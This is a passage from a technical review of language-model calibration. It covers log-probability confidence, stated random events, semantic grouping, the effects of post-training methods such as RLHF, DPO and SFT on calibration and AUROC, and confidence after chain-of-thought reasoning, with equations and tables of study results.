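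The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training still restrains the level of the logits. However, the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss does not directly raise or lower the overall level. If the level does track how much a model has learned, it must do so indirectly, for example through weights that many questions share.

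Later results with related scores are mixed. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested ways to detect uncertain tokens in output from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The spread of the ten largest logits identified only 36% of them, and the margin between the top two logits had close to chance overall accuracy. A detector also trained on the model's internal activations identified 74%. Neither simple score was Ma and colleagues' measure, but the results suggest that raw logits aren't a dependable signal in every setting.

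*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to closed models. It trains an open model to reproduce a closed model's responses, then estimates the evidence from the open model's logits. However, the overall level of the two models' logits may differ even when their responses are similar.

### Stated chance events

A prompt that describes a random event lets us compare output probabilities directly with known odds. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten such prompts and told them to reply only with the result. A second version of each prompt specified the distribution with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They ran each version five times per model. For six of the prompts, the table compares the average probability of the chosen response with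 its chance under a uniform distribution.

| Prompt | Uniform chance | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, specified | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.978 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |
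| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.7 |

Every response was a possible outcome, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls. Specifying the distribution usually brought GPT-4.1 closer to the correct probabilities, though it remained far off on most prompts. It made DeepSeek more extreme on four of the ten prompts. When told to pick a card at random, DeepSeek chose the seven of hearts every time.

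DeepSeek's reported probabilities may not describe the distribution it sampled from. If its probabilities of rolling a 4 had really averaged 0.3 and 0.593 in the two versions, ten 4s in a row would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. GPT-4.1's figures don't have this problem.

Both models could explain the correct odds in conversation, so we can't interpret GPT-4.1's probability of 0.924 for "4" as a belief that a fair die lands on 4 that often. This is good evidence that a model can produce a response without believing it. But these prompts have no correct answer, so they don't test whether log-probabilities help identify errors on factual questions.

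### Calibration over groups of equivalent answers

For open-ended factual questions, one can add up the probability of every response with the same meaning and check whether the total is calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple use a function B that maps each response *z* to a short answer. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both map to "Paris". The model's confidence in answer *k* to question *x* is then

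$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

There are too many possible responses to list, so the total probability of the responses that give a particular answer is estimated by sampling 50 responses and counting how many give that answer. The model is calibrated if the most common answer's share of the samples matches how often that answer is right. For example, among questions where the share is 0.7, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

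Nakkiran and colleagues also propose a reason base models should have this property. Suppose a model's top answer has a share of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving probability away from every wording of that answer until its share is 0.6 would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* relies on a similar assumption, but Nakkiran and colleagues' adjustment has to apply to meanings.

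That makes the adjustment harder to learn, because a model writes one token at a time. To make all "Paris" responses less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on, before it has written an answer, so it must already be able to predict which answer it will give. The group proves that a small extra computation is enough once the model can make such predictions, but not that the model will learn that computation in pretraining.

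The theory therefore predicts good calibration in base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, which don't minimise log loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the model often can't predict its final answer from the question alone.

More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems, largely supported this. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

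In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. Both were trained to minimise log loss. The third version, which had additional training on preferences between responses, was much worse calibrated.

Written reasoning worsened calibration in base models by making them underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 1. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned in writing were also underconfident on these problems, but were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

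Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier, as the theory requires. But the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, and almost all the hard-to-predict ones involved written reasoning. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

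The theory doesn't rule out good calibration in other models, and Müller and colleagues found that answer consistency was well calibrated in tuned and reasoning models on long responses. The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training data. The group wouldn't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, for example, where common misconceptions in the training text favour wrong answers.

These results support Wagner and Abend's claim that the training objective matters, but they also limit it. Wagner and Abend expect that if a base model learned from text made up of guesses, a question prompt will make it favour its single best guess. The base models in these tests had five example questions with answers in their prompts, and they still spread their probability roughly in line with their accuracy. This is probably because people who write down answers to trivia questions usually know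 them. Such text mostly contains correct answers instead of best guesses, so when a model can't tell which answer is correct, it minimises its loss by spreading its probability according to the evidence. When a base model answers directly, the probability of an answer, added up over its wordings, therefore behaves much like a degree of belief.

### Predicting correctness without expressing belief

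Even where output probabilities aren't beliefs, they can still predict errors. The penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts out calibrated on questions with two candidates, and training rewards it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If training also subtracts β times the usual measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best achievable margin for an answer that has a chance *b* of being right is

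$$m = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \frac{2b-1}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.05, an answer believed at 0.6 gets a margin of 4.4 and a probability of 0.988, while one believed at 0.7 gets a margin of 8.8 and a probability of 0.9999. Neither probability equals the belief, but the margin always rises with *b*, so ranking answers by margin still ranks them by belief. Actual training also rewards things other than correctness and may stop well short of this optimum, so the example shows only that extreme probabilities are compatible with a sound ranking.

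Recalibration doesn't require the scores to express belief either, because its estimates come from labelled answers. If 80% of labelled answers with a certain margin are right, 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that a new answer of the same kind with that margin is right. Wagner and Abend's argument therefore limits how we interpret token probabilities more than how we use them.

This reply is strongest when the candidates are fixed and exactly one is correct, as in a multiple-choice test. The letters A to D leave little room for alternative wordings, and probability cannot be split between two correct answers. A small margin then means that the model gave substantial probability to a wrong answer or failed to choose the right one.

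A low probability on an open-ended question can have several causes. A model might give its top answer a probability of 0.38 both when asked to name any president, where nearly every alternative is also right, and when guessing an obscure birth year. Recalibrating that probability can't separate the two cases. Grouping responses by meaning removes the effect of wording but not the effect of having several correct answers. If a model names five different presidents equally often, each gets a confidence of only 0.2, although all five are right.

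When a question has one correct answer, grouping sampled responses by meaning can make the probabilities of tuned models useful again. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on short open-ended questions. They fitted one temperature on a calibration set, sampled responses at that temperature and grouped those with the same meaning. This improved both calibration and discrimination compared with the fixed temperatures researchers commonly use. Discrimination can improve because the temperature changes which responses the model produces, and therefore how much they agree. More flexible corrections did worse, which Lamb and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting on filler words.

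Developers can also change the training objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for agreement among correct responses and discourages agreement among wrong ones. This lowered ECE by up to 57% and raised AUROC by up to 12% compared with the original models, averaged over four sets of open-ended questions.

Real randomness is a harder case, because the user needs the odds themselves. A ranking can still help if the odds differ from case to case, as they did for incomes in the census study. But GPT-4.1's probabilities for the specified chance events are in the wrong order. It gave a probability of 0.924 to the die roll it chose and 0.5 to its choice in rock, paper, scissors, although the uniform chances are one sixth and one third. No increasing function of these two scores can therefore correct both. A very high temperature, applied to the possible outcomes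 alone, would bring both prompts close to equal odds, but it would also give nearly equal odds for a loaded die, where they would be wrong.

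## Whether post-training destroys information or only sharpens it

Chat models are usually more confident than the base models they came from, but that alone doesn't show whether post-training removed information. Post-training might multiply every margin by the same factor, add the same amount to each, or change them in ways unrelated to whether the answers are right. Rescaling can reverse the first two changes but not the third.

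### What a reward does to a margin

Reinforcement learning for chat models typically rewards good responses and penalises the model for drifting away from its original version. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

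Here r is the reward, π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] to have the same value for every answer. Setting the values for answers *a* and *b* equal and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

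At this optimum, which real training may not reach, the new margin is the old margin plus the reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 adds 10 to the margin.

Suppose the reward is 0.2 times the log-probability that the original model gave each answer, as might roughly happen if raters prefer answers to which the model already assigned high probability. With β = 0.1, every margin triples. Dividing by a temperature of 3 restores the original probabilities exactly, for any number of candidates.

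If the reward adds a bonus of 1 for whichever answer the original model ranked first, margins of 2 and 4 become 12 and 14. The questions stay in the same order of confidence, and an intercept of −10 restores the original margins, which no temperature can do.

Rewards can also differ for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as wording or the position of an option. Suppose the original margins of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by 1.5. AUROC is then Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86. If the reward differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and β is 0.1, training adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the margins. The standard deviation of each group rises to √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and AUROC falls to Φ(1.5/√20) = 0.63. Adding a constant 10 to every margin as well changes nothing, because both averages move together. (This assumes that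 the margins are large enough for the noise not to change any answers.)

A weaker penalty does more damage. With the same rewards, AUROC would be 0.77 at β = 0.3 and 0.57 at β = 0.05. Rescaling the new margins cannot separate the noise from the signal. But the noise is fixed for each prompt, so other measurements, such as one with the answer letters swapped, might reduce it.

Rewards that track correctness can instead add information. If the reward difference in the same example averages 0.6 higher for right answers, AUROC rises to 0.95. Post-training could therefore improve the ranking in one model and damage it in another, which may partly explain why Müller's group found such large differences between providers.

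### Preference collapse

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on raters' preferences between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. Its loss leads to a similar formula, in which the best margin is the original model's margin plus log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/β, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the first response. If two responses are equally likely under the original model and 60% of raters prefer the first, then with β = 0.1 the margin rises from 0 to 4.05, which gives the first response a probability of 0.98. If each pair has only one rating, *p* is effectively 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

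Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a model that favours a response more strongly than the raters did. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where aligned models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

To describe when calibration can be repaired, they define a target model, which has the highest accuracy possible with an ECE of zero. Its accuracy, ACC\*, divides models into two regimes:

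$$\text{calibratable } (\mathrm{ACC} < \mathrm{ACC}^*):\quad 0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(\mathrm{ACC}^* - \mathrm{ACC})$$

$$\text{non-calibratable } (\mathrm{ACC} > \mathrm{ACC}^*):\quad 0 < \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(\mathrm{ACC} - \mathrm{ACC}^*)$$

If ACC\* is 60%, for example, a model with 50% accuracy can have any ECE from 0 to 0.2, while a model with 70% accuracy can't have an ECE of 0. The upper bounds hold only for well-trained models. The proof compares a model's probabilities with the target's. The average distance between the two is at least a constant times the gap in accuracy, and for every accuracy, some model has a distance of at most twice the gap. ECE, which here covers the probabilities of all the options, can't exceed that distance.

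The threshold makes sense only as a limit on what a particular architecture and training method achieve. The theorems assume that a model can represent any probability distribution, and such a model could always be recalibrated. Giving every chosen answer a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would bring the ECE of those answers to zero. Setting the other options' probabilities to match how often each is right would do the same for the full measure. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold.

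Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains an aligned model to predict the correct letter on 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU and two other datasets. A second version, RCFT, adds a calibration penalty and also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further. In each round, RCFT sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy of each bin, and pulls the model's top probability for each question towards its bin's accuracy. The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

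| Model | ECE, aligned | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

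CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and kept most of the benefits of alignment. GPT-4 chose CFT's responses over those of the aligned models in 46% to 62% of comparisons. But when ECE covered all the options instead of only the chosen one, scaling with a single temperature did better on all four models, with an ECE of 0.034 to 0.049 compared with 0.058 to 0.080 for CFT.

These results show that the overconfidence is reversible, but not that the aligned models' margins had kept their information. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration, accuracy and response quality but not AUROC, and training on 3,000 labelled questions can add information that the old margins didn't contain. ECE can also fall while a model gets worse. When they trained a model on the calibration penalty alone, its ECE fell almost to zero because it was guessing at random.

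### Different training methods on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* also measured discrimination. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GRPO and DPO, using the same data from seven tasks. SFT imitates correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label on four tasks and, on the other three, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

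| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO lowered ECE but made confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. ECE probably fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which stayed too high. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, DPO raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. GRPO left average AUROC unchanged, but AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.700 on news classification and rose from 0.829 to 0.869 on trivia.

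AUROC can fall even if training adds no noise. If a model learns to correct the mistakes it was least sure of, the remaining mistakes are harder to detect, so AUROC falls even if the margins on all the other questions stay the same. The comparison also starts from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure the effect of that earlier training. SFT also had a direct advantage because the training data included examples of judging answers as right or wrong.

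*Know When You're Wrong* attributes the difference in calibration to the training objectives, much as Wagner and Abend do. Of the three methods, only SFT minimises log loss on the correct answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same contrast. GRPO improved accuracy but left most confidences near 1, while SFT reduced ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation.

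SFT can also improve the ranking on some open-ended tasks. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well average token probability ranked outputs, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.09 to 0.37 for translation from English to Afrikaans and from 0.06 to 0.35 for reading comprehension. On GSM8K, the score stayed close to zero.

A confidence score can also remain informative but reverse direction, so that higher confidence goes with wrong answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They tested whether confidence at the first token of a response, before any reasoning, predicted which problems a model would solve. Their measure is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Averaged over four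 benchmarks, AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after reinforcement learning.

An AUROC of 0.320 means the model was usually more confident on the problems it failed than on those it solved. Reversing the confidence ranking would give 0.680, better than the original model. On MATH500, the largest benchmark, the reversed score would reach 0.745, compared with 0.613 for the original model. Temperature scaling can't reverse a ranking, but Platt scaling can if it fits a negative slope. One would need labelled examples to know that the ranking should be reversed, and the reversal may not hold for other kinds of problem.

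### Separating the tuning from the chat template

Most comparisons of base and chat models change both the weights and the prompt format, because the chat model receives its prompt in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by also testing tuned models without the template. They used MMLU questions and computed ECE from the probabilities of all four options.

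| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
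| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. The tuned weights therefore cause most of the added miscalibration, but some of it depends on the prompt format.

The group then showed each model a question and a proposed answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. When it appeared as the model's own reply, the probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher on average, and ratings in words, converted to a numerical scale, were 26.8 points higher. The answer was identical in both versions, so the extra confidence can't be evidence that it is correct. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 0.098 for the probability of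 "true" and by 0.261 for ratings in words, without any retraining.

The reported averages are not enough to tell whether the extra confidence is a constant shift in log-odds or noise that varies from answer to answer.

If post-training only stretched a model's scores uniformly or added a bonus to its original favourite, the top option would never change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions. Qwen2.5-7B comes close to pure sharpening. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 72% while its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213, and the two versions agreed on at least 1,104 of 1,200 commonsense questions. Mistral-7B changed more, with accuracy on the commonsense questions rising from 57.4% to 69.2%, so tuning must have reordered the options on many of them. No rescaling could therefore turn the tuned model's scores back into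 the base model's.

### Between the base and tuned weights

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, varied the amount of tuning while keeping the prompt the same. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result to the base weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning.

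Each model had to draw 200 times from each of five stated distributions, such as A with 70% probability and B with 30%. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and observed shares. In this example, always answering A gives an error of 0.3. The table shows the average error and the average probability of the most likely answer.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
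|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2, top probability | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, top probability | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

The OLMo-2 row covers only supervised fine-tuning. Using the model's published intermediate versions, Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, to 0.411 after DPO and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore worsened calibration here, although it had improved it in the experiments on labelled answers. The data may explain the difference, since a general instruction dataset doesn't teach a model how often its answers are right. Further training alone wasn't the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5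 trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model.

One could try to repair a tuned model with the same procedure. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended base and tuned weights and measured accuracy and calibration on standard benchmarks. On GPQA, a blend with 70% of the weight on the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 33.0% and an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the tuned model alone. A blend can therefore improve both accuracy and calibration, but it may also weaken safety training. Toxicity rose as the blends moved closer to the base model.

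Blending puts back some of the base model's weights, so these repairs don't show that the tuned model still contained the information. They help anyone who has both sets of weights, but not someone who can see only a chat model's log-probabilities.

Asking a tuned model to describe a distribution, instead of drawing from it, gives better evidence that information survives. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities for the five distributions, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it drew single answers. The model could report the odds accurately even though its answer probabilities didn't reflect them.

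No single temperature or intercept would have recovered those odds. For the 70–30 distribution, the margin between GPT-4o's top two answers was 14.75. The correct margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the right temperature would be about 17. For a 50–30–20 distribution, the margin was 3.75, and the right temperature for the top two answers would be about 7. For two equally likely answers, the margin was 9.21, which no finite temperature can reduce to zero. The required intercepts also differ, at about −13.9, −3.2 and −9.2 respectively. But like the earlier coin flips and die rolls, these tasks don't test whether margins help identify errors on factual questions.

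### When preventing overconfidence leaves less to recover

If overconfidence is often easy to correct afterwards, preventing it during training may be a mistake. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) made this argument about image and text classifiers in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, before chat models existed. They compared ordinary training with three forms of regularisation that discourage extreme outputs. One of these, label smoothing, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over all classes. The table gives ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and 20 Newsgroups (online discussion posts).

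| Dataset | Ordinary, raw | Smoothed, raw | Ordinary, rescaled | Smoothed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.11 | 5.22 |

Label smoothing had much lower ECE than ordinary training on all four datasets before rescaling, but higher ECE afterwards, though only negligibly so on CIFAR-100. Across all three forms of regularisation, ordinary training had lower ECE after rescaling in 11 of 12 comparisons.

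Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information about how hard each example is. They recorded when in training the network permanently learned each image, assuming that it learns harder images later. After ordinary training, each image's largest logit ranged widely and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing squeezed these logits into a narrow range where the early and late images overlapped. Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of regularisation, a loss that puts more weight on examples the network is already confident about. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this loss made overconfidence worse but gave lower ECE after temperature scaling than ordinary training did.

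The ECE figures alone don't prove that information was lost, since a constant forecast can also have a low ECE. Wang and colleagues also chose the regularisation strength that gave the lowest ECE before rescaling, and another strength might have given a lower ECE after it. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found a similar problem in classifiers. They report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods meant to improve confidence estimates made it harder to detect misclassified cases, which depends on ranking cases by confidence. For models that predict numerical quantities, *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) found that adding regularisation to recalibration did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen other measures.

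*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing during instruction tuning lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. This helps users who take the probabilities at face value. For developers who plan to recalibrate with labelled examples, it is more useful to compare the smoothed and unsmoothed models after recalibration, using AUROC and the Brier score as well as ECE.

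## Which tokens carry the signal after written reasoning

Most of the log-probabilities discussed so far belong to an answer letter that the model gives straight away. Many current models first write out their reasoning, often over thousands of tokens, and this changes what the probability of the answer measures. The reasoning usually already contains the answer, so any remaining sign of doubt may be there instead of in the final answer.

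### Why the final answer is nearly certain

Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "so the total is 42. The answer is". The next token will almost certainly be 42, even if the correct total is 36, because the model only has to repeat its conclusion. The token's probability therefore shows how well the answer fits the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, define the model's confidence in an answer *a* to a question *x* as a sum over every line of reasoning *r* that it might write:

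$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(a \mid r, x)\,P(r \mid x)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to 42 in 60% of attempts and to 36 in the other 40%, and that the model then repeats its conclusion with a probability of 0.999. Over all attempts, the probability of 42 is about 0.6. But a single attempt shows 0.999 for whichever answer it reached, because the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes. Answer consistency estimates the overall probability from a sample of solutions.

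Models often reach their final answer long before they finish writing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared trial answers at each reasoning step with the final answer in five reasoning models. It found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models at different points and measured the probability of the correct answer. When a model got the answer right, this probability typically jumped at one point instead of rising gradually.

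*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested whether the written conclusion causes the high confidence. The researchers took 3,900 questions about images for which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer while reasoning, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured how well the probabilities ranked the answers using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The ratio was 0.141 with the original reasoning and 0.475 with the mentions masked, close to the 0.498 the model achieved when it answered without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers were identical in all three versions with reasoning, so the mentions must have hidden much of the signal.

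A version of the model trained to reason showed the same problem. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the ratio for answer probability was 0.432 for the ordinary model and 0.011 for the reasoning model, while the ratio for answer consistency improved from 0.345 to 0.767. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, however, the consistency ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.223.

Text-only models also become more confident after reasoning, although Müller's group found some whose probabilities stayed spread across the answer letters. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had seven models from 2024 answer MMLU questions both directly and after reasoning. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, its accuracy could not change, but ECE rose for all seven models. It rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Confidence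 rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, perhaps partly because confidence in right answers was already closer to 1.

Models differ in how much ranking ability remains. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, measured the probabilities that six reasoning models assigned to answer options after writing out their reasoning. AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 and was below 0.57 for four of the six.

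### The answer or the whole response

If the answer tokens carry little signal, the tokens before them may carry more. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared both sets of tokens on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The study tested five open models on 1,319 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), 400 from GSMHard (a harder version with larger numbers) and 300 from SVAMP (simpler word problems).

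They averaged token probabilities in two ways. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p<sub>n</sub>, these are

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

The geometric average is more sensitive to a single unlikely token than the arithmetic average. If all 100 tokens in a response have a probability of 0.99, both averages are 0.99. If one token's probability drops to 0.01, the arithmetic average falls to 0.980 and the geometric average to 0.946.

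The table gives ECE on GSMHard. P(True) is again the model's judgement of its own answer, and the dropout method is explained below.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer tokens, arithmetic | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
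| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the arithmetic average over the whole response had a lower ECE than the arithmetic average over the answer tokens. The same was true of the geometric average in 13 of them.

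The whole response can have lower ECE without carrying more signal, because its many free choices of wording lower the average confidence whether or not the answer is right. Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic average was well calibrated on GSM8K (ECE 0.053, accuracy 82%). On GSMHard, accuracy was only 35%, but average confidence was still about 0.81, assuming the scores were too high throughout. Confidence barely changed when accuracy fell, so the good calibration on GSM8K was partly luck.

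Ma and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores allow a rough test. If the model's confidence scores exceed its accuracy by *d* on average, subtracting *d* from each one lowers the Brier score by d² without changing the ranking. The table below applies this correction to the GSMHard results, using ECE for *d*. The two are equal if the confidence scores are too high at every level. The constant forecast gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

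| Model | Constant | Answer tokens, shifted | Whole response, geometric, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.192 |

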